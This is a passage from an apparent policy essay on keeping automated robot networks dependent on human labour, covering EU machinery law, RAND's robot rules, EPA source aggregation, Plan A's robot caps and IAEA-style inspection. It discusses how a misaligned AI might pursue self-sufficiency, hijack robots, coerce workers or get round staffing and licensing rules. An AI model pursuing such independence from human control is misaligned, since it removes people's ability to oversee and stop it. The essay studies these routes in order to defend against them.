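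Diem and colleagues suggest using this approach to design economic stress tests. An assessor of a robot network could adapt it by withdrawing the staff from different groups of plants. The main danger is wrongly concluding that the network is self-sufficient, because it might pass every scenario tested and still fail in one that nobody thought of. Even a network of only 100 plants has 161,700 possible groups of three.

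A live drill, in which people stay away from selected plants, would give better evidence about those plants. But it would be even more likely to raise false alarms about the network, since stocks and human suppliers elsewhere could keep the plants running. FANUC's claim of 30 days without staff is in effect the result of such a drill. It doesn't show whether the robots could run for a year, or for 30 days if FANUC's suppliers had also stopped work.

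Real disruptions test the whole economy at once and can expose dependencies that nobody had recorded. According to BIS, supply-chain disruptions during the pandemic, including in older chips, raised the prices of cars, household appliances and medical devices. The pandemic also took many people away from their jobs, so it is the closest thing to a large experiment in removing human labour.

Diem and colleagues used this experiment in a 2023 study. They reduced each Hungarian firm's capacity by the same percentage as its employment had fallen between January and May 2020. After the losses had spread through the network, output was 11.5 per cent lower. Hungary's actual GDP fell by 14.2 per cent in the second quarter, which is fairly close, though GDP and total output are different measures.

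The model assumes that capacity always falls in proportion to staff, which is part of what an assessor would want to find out. It therefore treats every worker as equally necessary. If a robot factory sent home its only four supervisors, it would lose all its capacity in the model, even if it could run for another month without them. This method would probably miss closure in a highly automated network.

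Comparing each firm's actual output with its staffing would avoid that assumption. If a factory lost half its workers and produced as much as before, it may not have needed them. But the remaining staff may have worked harder or helped from home, so treating steady output as independence could raise a false alarm. Output can also fall for reasons other than staffing. Customers bought less during lockdowns, so some factories probably made less even though their machines could have carried on. An assessor who blamed the missing workers could fail to detect closure.

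Cotra proposes a more gradual approach. She wants somebody to map everything that goes into producing AI, including how automated the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the power industry are, and to record what people and robots do at each step. The map would help answer the question "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" She would then track that number over time.

The map would be useful, but the number would be hard to define. Suppose a network relies on 1,000 people who work in 500 pairs, and either member of a pair can do the whole job. If one person from every pair died, the AIs would be unaffected by the 500 deaths, but the network would stop if both members of a single pair died. The number therefore depends on which people die, and the assessor would have to know who can cover for whom.

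Cotra also argues that if a current model tried to take over the world, it would try to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch AI systems' behavior for signs of this. An order for six years of spare chips might be one such sign, although a manufacturer worried about a shortage might place the same order.

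## What would a limit on single machines or plants catch, and what would it miss?

A law about single machines avoids most of these detection problems. An inspector can examine a robot to see whether it has hands, how fast it moves and what kind of computer it carries, whereas she can't find out what would happen if everybody in the economy stopped work. Much of the law she would need already exists.

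### The case for unit-level rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a manufacturer to show that a machine meets a list of health and safety requirements before selling it. The manufacturer must put its name and address on the machine, along with the model, the year and any serial number, and keep the technical documents for ten years. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check the machine's safety. If a machine turns out not to meet the requirements, the manufacturer must correct the fault, withdraw the model from sale or recall it.

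If the EU used this system to ban robots that can change their own batteries, an inspector could buy a robot and run its battery down to see whether it replaced the battery itself. UBTech's Walker S2 would presumably fail. The inspector could identify the manufacturer from the label, and one failed test could lead to the recall of every robot of that model. Software would be harder to check, but the regulation helps. According to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery industry group CEMA, software that makes decisions as part of a safety function must store data on each decision.

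The duties also apply to a company that builds machines for its own use. If a company's factory made robots only for its other plants, the company would still have to assess those robots, so a network of plants would not be exempt just because it sold nothing.

Rules about staffing would fit better in workplace law. The regulation lets member states protect workers who install or use machinery, provided they don't require changes to the machine that conflict with EU rules. But a member state can't keep a compliant machine off the market for reasons the regulation already covers. A national ban on self-repairing robots would need a justification outside those reasons, and an EU-wide ban would be legally safer.

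Manufacturers usually do the testing required before sale themselves, so it is less strict than it sounds. The European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)* notes that only six categories of machinery need an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission can change the list, but it has to weigh the probability and severity of harm to people, using evidence such as accident data from at least the previous four years. A robot that repaired other robots perfectly would cause no accidents, so accident data would give the Commission no reason to list it. Existing law could handle the paperwork for a rule about self-sufficiency, but legislators would have to add self-sufficiency as a reason for regulating a machine.

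### RAND's plan for dangerous robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, contains detailed unit-level proposals. Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer able to run AGI. Such a robot could do almost any job, so anyone who took control of it could use it for almost any attack.

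Their main concern is hijacking. In their example, an attacker takes over robots, drones and driverless vehicles around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Some carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while others block the highways and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. The attacker could be a hostile state or a misaligned AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a later RAND exercise on a similar theme, the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which participants played senior US officials who had to recommend a response.

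An attack that lasts a day needs charged batteries but no mines or chip plants, so hijacked robots could cause a catastrophe without being anywhere near self-sufficient. Vermeer and colleagues mention that people could also come to depend on robots. After an attack, society might not have enough trained people to repair its infrastructure, because robots had taken over so much of that work.

They oppose most blanket bans because the features that make a robot dangerous also make it valuable, but they would ban armed, generally capable robots running AGI in every civilian setting. They would vary other restrictions by context. Robot vacuums would need few rules in homes and offices, might need more on a military base, and would be banned from command centres and the Oval Office. Robots with the worrying combination of features might face bans in sensitive places and careful regulation elsewhere.

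Their main design principle is "least functionality", borrowed from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software it needs for its job, and anyone who wants to add a capability should have to justify it. A robot that never has to pick anything up shouldn't have arms, and one that moves boxes slowly doesn't need a powerful motor or a computer large enough to run AGI.

Vermeer and colleagues also list some specific rules that governments might consider:

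- Robots would run on narrow, specialised AI, and AGI could not write or download a robot's control software without human authorisation.
- Software updates would arrive only by cable, at an authorised charging station.
- Wireless control would go through an encrypted channel reserved for authorised people.
- Robots would broadcast their location and status.

Some of these measures would make self-sufficiency harder to achieve, although that isn't their purpose. Specialised robots have trouble taking over one another's jobs, so a network of them would have less spare capacity to replace people. Location signals would help an assessor count robots. A limit on onboard computers would achieve less by itself, because an AI in a distant data centre could still give the orders, as in Feynman's plan for the Autofac. The restriction on wireless control would prevent that, but only if the authorised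 controllers were people.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in such restrictions. Governments, companies and others would first have to agree that a restriction was worth its economic cost. Malicious builders would ignore it, and legitimate manufacturers might comply with the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots in use. Vermeer and colleagues conclude that few restrictions, if any, would be free of regrets.

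The problem of scale is probably worse for software than for hardware. Robots of the same model have the same arms, so inspectors could learn a lot about a million of them by taking apart a few dozen. But a software update after the inspection could change what all of them can do overnight.

One of RAND's examples already covers more than single machines. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that governments could ban completely autonomous "end-to-end" operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits don't justify the extreme risks. Such a ban would make it illegal to run a chemical reactor, a packing robot and a driverless lorry in sequence, even if each were legal on its own. To enforce it, an inspector would have to follow the product from one machine to the next. The inspector would also need to know how much human involvement was enough, since a company might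 add one person to press a button before the lorry left.

### How a closed network could obey every rule

A network could have all three features that worry RAND without putting them in one robot. Wheeled carts could move things, arms bolted to the floor could have dexterous hands, and a computer in a cabinet could run the AI. When an arm failed, a cart would carry it to another arm, which would repair it on the computer's instructions. Banning robots that combine all three features would therefore do very little to keep the network dependent on people, though it would still reduce the danger from hijacking, because an arm bolted to the floor can't move into a crowd.

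Other unit-level rules have similar gaps. A network could comply with a ban on self-repair by having its robots repair one another, and with a limit on robots' working lives by having them build replacements. It could comply with a staffing rule by employing people for work that idle robots could do. A law requiring someone to be on duty at all times in each of 100 plants would take 16,800 hours of staffing a week, or 420 people working 40 hours each. If they all left, the network would be breaking the law but might keep running.

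A unit-level rule would have a better chance of working if it gave people control over something every machine needed. For example, a law might require each robot to shut down unless a licensed person renewed its electronic key once a year. An inspector could test this lock by setting the robot's clock past the key's expiry date. If every robot had such a lock and none could remove it, the network could run for at most a year without people.

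A network able to build robots could probably build some without locks, so the rule would work only as long as people checked the factories as well as the robots. A failure in the licensing system could also shut down robots that people relied on.

The opposite mistake is to burden a plant that could not keep running without people. Fabco-Air's machine tools can run all weekend unattended, but only after staff have set them up. If staff now cover 40 hours a week, a rule requiring somebody to be present whenever the machines run would add up to 128 more hours of staffing a week, or a little over three full-time jobs. The company would have to pay for this even though its machines might not last a week without human help. Fire safety or other concerns may justify such a rule, but the plant is not self-sufficient enough to justify it on that ground.

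An exemption for short unattended runs would help. The law might let plants run for up to three days with nobody present, which would cover an ordinary weekend. But a plant in a closed network could also comply by having somebody visit every third day just to look around.

### When several machines count as one

Legislators might try to fix these problems by making the unit larger, as the Machinery Regulation already does to some extent. Under the Regulation, a group of machines counts as a single machine if they serve the same purpose and their builder has arranged and controlled them "so that they function as an integral whole".

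If an engineering firm buys a robot arm, a conveyor and a press and links them into a production line, the line is also a machine and somebody has to assess it, even though each part has already passed its own assessment. The line may have hazards that none of its parts had, such as a conveyor that keeps feeding a jammed press. The definition of a machine mentions neither ownership nor distance, so in principle it could cover machines that belong to different companies or stand far apart.

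But the assessment would still be about health and safety, and the regulation excludes many things a network needs, including most motor vehicles, ships, trains and high-voltage transformers, as well as many electric motors that fall under other EU laws. A driverless lorry carrying parts between two factories would therefore usually be outside its scope, even if the regulation covered both factories.

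The regulation might also miss when a group of machines stopped needing people. An unplanned change to a machine counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A software update that enabled a warehouse's robots to repair one another safely would not count, even though the warehouse might no longer need human mechanics.

These rules are about to replace an older EU directive. According to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the general starting date is 20 January 2027, and machines lawfully sold before then under the directive can stay on the market. The EU amended the regulation again in July 2026 as part of simplifying its AI law. The list of changes in Certifico's *Regulation on machinery* (2026) includes Articles 8, 20 and 47, but not the definition of machinery in Article 3.

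### The gas plant and its hundred wells

The same question arises for whole sites in American air-pollution law. The Clean Air Act requires a special operating permit for each "major source", which generally means one that could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore has to decide when several sites count as one source. It combines them only if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on contiguous or adjacent properties and are under common control.

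In *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the meaning of "adjacent". Summit owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, and about 100 wells that supplied the plant through underground pipes. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, spread over about 43 square miles. The plant could emit just under 100 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, and adding the emissions of any one well would take the total over the threshold.

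Both sides agreed that the sites had the same owner and belonged to the same industry. EPA argued that the sites were also adjacent because together they made one product. EPA had used this reasoning for decades. It once treated a mine and a plant 35 to 40 miles apart as a single source because a pipeline joined them, but it treated two fuel terminals less than a mile apart as separate because their operations were unrelated.

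Two of the three judges ruled that "adjacent" refers only to physical closeness, and sent the case back to EPA. They pointed out that EPA had considered a test of functional relationships in 1980 and rejected it as "highly subjective". Summit's case seemed to confirm this, since EPA had taken nearly five years and at least 25 conference calls to reach its decision.

Judge Moore dissented, arguing that how sites work together can help show whether a given distance counts as close. The wells fed only this plant, through pipes built for the purpose, and at least a dozen were within a mile of it.

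The majority accepted a stronger objection to EPA's approach from the oil industry's lobby group. Pipelines connect nearly every oil and gas facility to others, so a test based on connections could keep adding sites across the whole country. The result would also change whenever a company opened or closed a well. Anyone assessing a robot network would have both problems.

The EPA at first declined to apply the ruling outside the court's region, according to Bumpers and Williams (2013) in *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*. It later adopted a position closer to the court's. Its *"Adjacent" Guidance* (2019) makes physical proximity the only test of adjacency, except in oil and gas production and processing, which has separate rules. The guidance sets no maximum distance, according to LexBlog.

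EPA had already narrowed the meaning of "common control". It used to treat shared workers, shared equipment or one site's dependence on another as possible signs of control. In April 2018, it considered Meadowbrook, a company that planned to process gas from a separately owned Pennsylvania landfill. EPA (2018) decided that control should mean the power to dictate decisions that affect the other site's pollution obligations. Pennsylvania could therefore treat the landfill and the gas plant as separate sources. EPA applied the same test to another pair of facilities that October.

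EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated on 1 October 2026, lists the 2018 letters and the 2019 memorandum as current guidance. They already matter to the AI industry because companies are building power plants beside their data centres. According to *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, by the Texas law firm Jackson Walker, treating a power plant and a data centre as one source can push their combined emissions over the threshold for stricter permits.

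### A depot that serves four plants

Suppose a robot depot repairs the machines in a steel mill, a chemical plant, a chip plant and a robot factory. All five are in one industrial park, but each has a different owner. The plants would stop within a month without the depot, and the depot gets its robots and materials from the plants. Together, the five need only ore and sunlight from outside, so they could run without people.

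Under the Machinery Regulation, the depot's repair line might count as one machine, but the depot and the plants together probably would not, because each plant has its own purpose and control system. The answer would be less clear if a single AI ran all five as parts of one production process, since the definition doesn't specify how close the control has to be. Even then, the assessment would not cover whether the machines could do without people.

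EPA would also treat the plants as separate. The depot has no power to decide how the steel mill complies with pollution rules, and since 2018 EPA has not accepted dependence alone as proof of control. Before then, the plants' shared repair equipment and dependence on the depot might have counted as common control, but EPA would still have treated them as separate because they are in different industries.

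| Approach | What makes several sites or machines one unit | Result for the depot and plants |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A shared purpose, and arrangement and control as a whole | Probably separate, unless one system runs all five |
| Clean Air Act before 2018 | Same industry, adjacency and common control, with dependence as possible evidence of control | Separate, because the industries differ |
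| Clean Air Act now | Same industry, physical closeness and power over the other site's decisions | Separate, because the industries and the owners differ |
| A test for self-sufficiency | The ability to keep one another running without people | One network |

If one company bought all five sites, they would meet EPA's test for common control, but the industry test would still separate the steel mill from the chip plant. The industry test suits air pollution rules because EPA wanted a source to resemble an ordinary plant. It would work poorly for self-sufficiency, because a network that can replace all its own parts has to include many industries.

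Changing the test to dependence would weaken one of the main advantages of unit-level rules: clear responsibility. Meadowbrook had warned the authorities that if they treated it and the landfill as one source, an official at the landfill would have to certify that Meadowbrook's plant obeyed the law, and could face criminal liability if it didn't. But the landfill had no access to Meadowbrook's equipment. The depot's manager would be in the same position if the law made her answer for a chip plant that she couldn't enter or shut down.

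### Splitting a network to stay below a threshold

Boundaries based on ownership also give companies a reason to divide themselves up. The National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018) warned that separating sites would turn them into "minor" sources, which avoid the stricter permits. NACAA (2018), an association of state and local air agencies, noted that EPA's new test for control could encourage companies to arrange their ownership with the test in mind. Both were predictions, and neither documented a company that had done this. But the boundary could matter a lot, since by Summit's figures one more well was enough to make its plant a major source.

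A robot law with a threshold would create the same incentive. Suppose any company with more than 1,000 robots needed a licence. A company with 5,000 could split into six companies with no more than 834 robots each, all under contract with the same repair depot. The robots would still repair one another, but none of the companies would need a licence. Many networks wouldn't have to split, because separate companies already own the mines, factories and power stations in most supply chains.

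Lowering the threshold to 100 robots would make splitting harder, since the company would need at least 50 subsidiaries. The limit would then also cover many ordinary warehouses that depend on people for nearly everything except moving boxes.

A better defence would be to count companies together if their machines repair or supply one another. This resembles the functional test that EPA rejected in 1980 and later lost in court for using. Regulators would have to decide how much repair work is enough for two companies to count as one, and whether to include the depot's chip supplier, the supplier's power station and the mine that provides the power station's copper. If they followed every link, they would treat most of the economy as a single unit.

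## What would a limit on the whole network look like?

A government could limit the number of robots in the whole country, so that it wouldn't have to decide which companies belong together. A company would then gain nothing by splitting into six, because the limit would count the robots of all six. This kind of law is an aggregate cap, which limits the total regardless of each robot's features. A government could also reserve certain jobs for people throughout the network, or make whoever coordinates the network responsible for keeping it dependent on people.

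### Plan A's zones and robot permits

The most concrete plan for a cap on the whole network is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI research and open their data centres to each other's auditors, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The economy still grows very fast during the delay.

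The countries in the agreement confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they do the data centres. They also let total robot and compute production grow at most fourfold each year, and companies need permits for their share. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and computing power equivalent to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies want more of both than the cap allows, so a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, about half of current annual US GDP.

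Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, justifies the zones by the balance of power and the risk of misuse, not by any aim of keeping people necessary. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and an equally large Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times the size of the Chinese one after a decade, and the United States could crush China. Misuse is a risk because the technology that cures cancer could also help somebody make a biological weapon.

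A fourfold limit is very loose by today's standards. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, or grows 26 per cent a year. It estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times present output. If humanoid production quadrupled every year, it would pass that ceiling in the third year. The shortage would then hold growth below Plan A's cap unless gearbox suppliers had expanded in time. Epoch AI expects them to expand over the coming years.

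The limit also allows faster growth than Binder estimates a fully automated economy could achieve, which is about one doubling a year. A cap like this would matter mainly in the early years, when robot production starts from almost nothing and can grow much faster than the rest of the economy, or much later, if Forethought is right that physical labour might eventually double in days.

Accounts of the plan differ on the growth limit. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that countries hold growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits. The two limits may apply to different periods. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the scenario's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040.

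### Why a capped network could still do without people

A cap limits how many robots a network has and how quickly it grows, but self-sufficiency depends on whether its members can replace one another. The invented network with an eigenvalue of 0.60 would have the same eigenvalue with 80 robots or 80 million, as long as every plant could work at the smaller size. A cap could keep a network dependent on people only if it were below the smallest size at which the network could make everything it needs. Estimates of that size vary so widely that legislators could not set the cap with any confidence.

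Plan A's figure looks far too high to do this. If a robot works at human speed for 160 hours a week, 80 million of them do as much work as 320 million people on 40-hour weeks. Cotra and Lee guess that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Most of the 80 million robots would presumably be making things for human customers, but if the people disappeared, those robots would be free to do other work. The comparison covers only the amount of labour, not whether the robots would have the necessary skills.

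The scenario has a cap and very little human work. By 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. The rest live on a dividend the government pays from the proceeds of growth. Such an economy might still depend on the 8 per cent who work, but the cap would not ensure that it did.

High permit prices might give companies a reason to keep some human workers. The effect would be weak at $200,000 per permit, because a robot that replaced four workers paid $50,000 each would save enough in wages to cover its permit within a year (ignoring the cost of the robot).

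A cap would give legislators more time to decide what to do about self-sufficiency. Starting from a million robots, a country that quadrupled its stock every year would reach 80 million in a little over three years. If a cap limited it to one doubling a year, it would take more than six. If legislators did nothing in the extra years, the network would reach the same point later.

The zones might be more useful than the cap. If all AI-enabled industry were inside a fence, whatever the network still got from people would have to cross it, as goods or as workers. Inspectors at the gate could record both, which would be much easier than tracing suppliers across an economy. They could see, for example, that a zone imported 5,000 chips a year and employed 300 laser technicians. They still wouldn't know whether the zone could make chips if the imports stopped, or how many it had in storage. Putting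 mines, foundries and robot factories in the same few places could also make it easier for them to supply one another.

### Who would count the robots?

Under Plan A, each government would accept a national cap on robots, divide it into permits and punish companies that built robots without them. The count would depend on how the law defined a robot. A company could put ten arms on one base and ask for a single permit, or build fewer machines that worked twice as fast. It could also make its robots last longer, if the cap applied to production rather than to the number in use.

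One reviewer on LessWrong, who largely endorses the scenario's advice, expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate. Equal limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on the number each country already had. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main agreement for a year or two, and wonders whether to give up on an international cap altogether.

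Plan A deals with this problem much better for chips. Only a few companies design AI chips, only a few factories make them, and most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. If they did equally well with 80 million robots, they would still miss 1.2 million. They would probably do worse, because a robot can work in any warehouse and many more companies can make one.

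One defence of chip controls is much weaker for robots. Some critics fear that Plan A would require a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that it would mostly inconvenience the chip industry, which would become one of the more heavily regulated industries in America. An H100 costs $40,000, so anything cheaper, such as a phone or laptop, almost certainly doesn't contain one. Robots have no such dividing line, since they include both robot vacuum cleaners and the factory arms that build them. Inspectors would have to enter ordinary workplaces to count robots.

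Some people would rather restrict the AI or its chips than the robots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving today's applications available. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter preferred a version of Plan A that heavily restricts the supply of computing power, and thought that in many cases this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Either approach would delay the arrival of an AI able to run a whole industrial network. A tight limit on chips would also limit robots, since every capable robot needs computing power.

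### Could a government enforce the cap?

The cap can be no stronger than the agreement behind it. Friedman's main complaint in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that Plan A assumes the political change it needs. By Plan A's own estimates, it has a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and the agreement, once made, has a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

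Friedman argues that China can direct companies, land and electricity on a huge scale but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military work. The United States is better at auditing, but a president can't simply reorganise private industry, because Congress, the courts and the states all have a say. He thinks Plan A gives each country the strengths of both. A robot cap would need both abilities, since officials would have to order factories to stop expanding and then let foreigners check that they had stopped.

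He would have the two sides begin with smaller steps, such as notifying each other of large projects, allowing limited access to declared civilian sites and making concessions that either side could reverse. For robots, the equivalent might be to exchange production figures without setting a limit.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement has no real procedure for making decisions. Countries would see one another's AI research and then bargain over what to ban, and the stronger ones would presumably get their way. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but thinks transparency with little structure would still be a large improvement. That may be true of AI training, where researchers can point to a specific method and argue about it. Self-sufficiency is harder to bargain over without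 agreed rules, because two governments could look at the same factories and honestly disagree about whether the factories still needed people.

The blogger Zvi collects many more reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Lee, who expects robots to need people for decades, wrote that the plan seemed so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Zvi's reply to those who think neither government would agree is "Not with that attitude", and he asks them for an alternative. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't address Friedman's argument about what each government is able to do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a stronger reply, that a partial or badly executed version of the plan would still help because checking and openness achieve a good deal by themselves. The zones would probably work better than the cap if only partly carried out, because records from half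 the zones would still be informative, while a cap covering half the world would mostly lead companies to build in the other half.

Forethought doubts that any government would enforce the agreement by force. If one country broke it, the other would be expected to destroy its data centres, chip factories and robots. If the robots survived, they could quickly rebuild everything else. Plan A therefore keeps each side's zones within its rival's reach. By then, however, the zones would contain most of the physical economy, and a country that attacked its rival's zones would expect to lose its own. One remedy Forethought mentions is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval.

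Forethought leans towards a different order, in which governments first ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave much less to destroy. It would also keep a robot network short of chips for longer, though Forethought's reasons are about the speed of AI progress.

### Reserving a step for people

A law could aim directly at keeping the network dependent on people by reserving some essential step in the supply chain for human workers. In one possible design, not an existing proposal, only people could assemble precision gearboxes. The law would apply to every company that made or used them, including companies that might develop a substitute. Inspectors would have to measure how many gearboxes the network had in stock and how long its machines would need to start making their own.

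The reservation would keep the network dependent only if that second period were longer than the network's runway, the time it could last on what it already had. Gearboxes are a poor choice. Suppose each lasts ten years and their ages are evenly spread, so that a tenth of the original number fail each year. If the network can get by with half its robots, it can last five years without any spares. If its machines could build a gearbox factory in three years, the network would decline for a time under the law and then recover.

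The figures in this table are invented, but they show why the right item is hard to find.

| Item reserved for people | How long the network lasts without it | How long machines need to start making it | Does the network still depend on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gearboxes | 5 years | 3 years | No |
| Lubricant | 6 months | 1 month | No |
| Photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical for making chips | 4½ years | 4 years | No |
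| Finished chips | 4 years | 5 years | Yes |

The harder something is to make, the longer it often lasts. Photoresist takes great skill to make and goes off within months, but if the supply stopped, only the chip factory would be affected at first. The robots would keep running on the chips they had, so the network would have six months of photoresist and then another four years of chips. A reserved step limits the network sooner when it is closer in the supply chain to the machines that need it.

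Chips pass the test in the table by only one year, so the law would also have to limit stockpiles and require monitoring for early work on a chip factory or on robots that need fewer chips. A limit on stockpiles would also hurt people, because companies keep spares to protect against fires, strikes and wars.

Know-how would be harder to control. A plant could obey the law, with people doing every reserved task, while cameras recorded them to train an AI to do the work. After a few years of this, the machines might need only months to take over those tasks. To prevent this, the law would have to forbid companies to record the work or train AI on it, but the recordings would be easy to hide. A better AI might also work out the tasks without recordings, so regulators would have to revise their estimates every time AI improved.

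A company might also keep people in the job in name only. If robots did the assembly and a person tightened the last screw, a human worker would have finished every gearbox, but the network could replace her with a robot right away. The law would have to specify how much of the job people must do, and inspectors would have to check that no machine nearby could do that part.

Reserving a step for people would take more workers as the network grew. Suppose each robot has ten precision gearboxes and a worker can assemble 1,000 a year. Building 80 million robots would then take 800,000 workers, and building four times as many the next year would take 3.2 million. The reserved step would therefore also limit how fast the network could grow, depending on how fast people could learn the trade. It would give those workers a great deal of power too, since a strike could stop the whole economy.

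Cotra's worry about coercion would apply to a law that reserved only a small job for people. An AI that had taken control would need just a few thousand gearbox workers, and it could threaten or bribe them. Reserving a step that takes hundreds of thousands of people in many places would make that harder, but it would cost much more.

Reserving several steps would be safer than reserving one, because the network would have to replace all of them in time. If it had a 30 per cent chance of replacing each of three steps, and the chances were independent, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of replacing all three. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, though, because an AI good enough to learn chipmaking from textbooks would likely be able to make gearboxes too.

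### Making the coordinator answerable

The manager of a robot depot can't fairly be held responsible for a chip plant that she has no power to shut down. But a company may have that power if its AI schedules repairs and deliveries for the depot and all the plants it serves, because the company can then see what each plant needs and change what the plants do. One possibility is a law that holds the company responsible for whether the whole group still depends on people.

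The coordinator might have to file an annual statement listing the jobs that people do, the goods that come from outside, how long the stocks of those goods would last, and how long machines would need to replace both the people and the goods. Regulators could then require the replacement time to exceed the life of the stocks by a safety margin. In the chip example, machines would need five years and the stocks would last four, so the margin is one year. If the law required two, the coordinator would have to run down its spares or leave more of the work to outside suppliers. Unlike a robot cap, this rule would measure something close to self-sufficiency itself, and it would let the company choose the cheapest way to stay dependent.

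The limit would depend heavily on the coordinator's own estimate of how quickly its machines could learn a new job. A company would have a strong incentive to claim that this would take ten years, and nobody could prove otherwise without trying it. Regulators would need their own engineers to make separate estimates, and probably some access to the AI to see what it could already do. The company might also be honestly mistaken, since many firms don't know where the chips in their products come from.

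The simplest way to evade the law would be to have no coordinator. Markets already link mines, factories and power stations without anyone directing the whole. A thousand companies, each with its own AI, could form a closed network by buying parts and repairs from one another at ordinary prices. Each would truthfully report that it controlled only its own plants, so the law would not apply to them, even though it would apply to a single firm running the same network.

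Legislators could appoint a coordinator, perhaps a public body to which every company in an automated zone had to report its stocks and suppliers. That would settle who is responsible, but it would create an institution able to see and perhaps direct an entire industrial economy. Its files would also be useful to an AI trying to manage without people, because they would list everything the network can't do without them, which is what the AI would have to learn.

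Fines and prison sentences affect companies and their managers, but they would have little effect on an AI that had stopped taking orders from either. A rule about coordinators could prevent companies from drifting into self-sufficiency for commercial reasons, which may well be the more likely route. To stop an AI that was deliberately pursuing independence, inspectors would have to find out early enough for someone to act.

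### How nuclear inspectors came to look at whole countries

Nuclear inspectors have already had to move from checking individual plants to assessing a whole system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they aren't using nuclear material to make any. For the treaty's first two decades, inspectors concentrated on the material countries had declared. At each facility they checked the accounts, measured samples, sealed containers and installed cameras. They aimed to notice in time if a "significant quantity" went missing. For plutonium this is 8 kg, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture.

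Inspectors using this method missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. They regularly visited the declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while scientists elsewhere on the same site worked on the programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods in buildings it had never declared. More careful checks of the declared material wouldn't have revealed this work.

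In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that countries can choose to sign. Countries that sign must report on activities such as uranium mining, fuel research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries now have one in force.

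The IAEA also developed the State-level approach, in which inspectors assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole to decide where to look. The main tool is acquisition path analysis. Analysts gather what they know about the country's mines, reactors, laboratories and industry, then list every technically plausible route by which it could obtain material for a weapon. For example, it might divert fuel from a declared reactor, build a secret enrichment plant, or combine imported material with a small secret plant. Analysts estimate how long the steps on each route would take, and plan inspections to detect the steps that matter most. They assess what the country could do without judging what it intends.

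As a result, two countries with similar reactors may receive different inspections. Under the older method, the same kind of facility got much the same treatment everywhere. From 2012, Russia and several other countries objected to the change. Russia argued that the new method gave IAEA staff too much discretion and had no clear legal basis. It also worried that staff would rely on intelligence from other governments, which could be false or politically motivated.

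The IAEA replied in reports to its board in 2013 and 2014 that the approach gave inspectors no new rights and countries no new duties, because it still had to fit within existing agreements. It said any differences in how it treated countries would depend on objective factors, such as the kinds of nuclear facility they had and the agreements they had signed, and that inspectors would check outside information before using it. This answered the legal objection better than the practical one. Analysts still have to decide which routes are plausible, and that decision can't be reduced to a formula.

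### Tracing the routes to self-sufficiency

Inspectors of a robot network could borrow the method. They would list each job or part that the network still gets from people, and then every way the network might replace it. For gearboxes, suppose they found four:

- The network could build a new gearbox factory, which would take three years.
- It could convert a plant that makes machine tools, which would take 18 months.
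- It could redesign its robots to use hydraulic drives, which would take four years.
- It could buy from an automated factory outside the inspected area, which would take a month.

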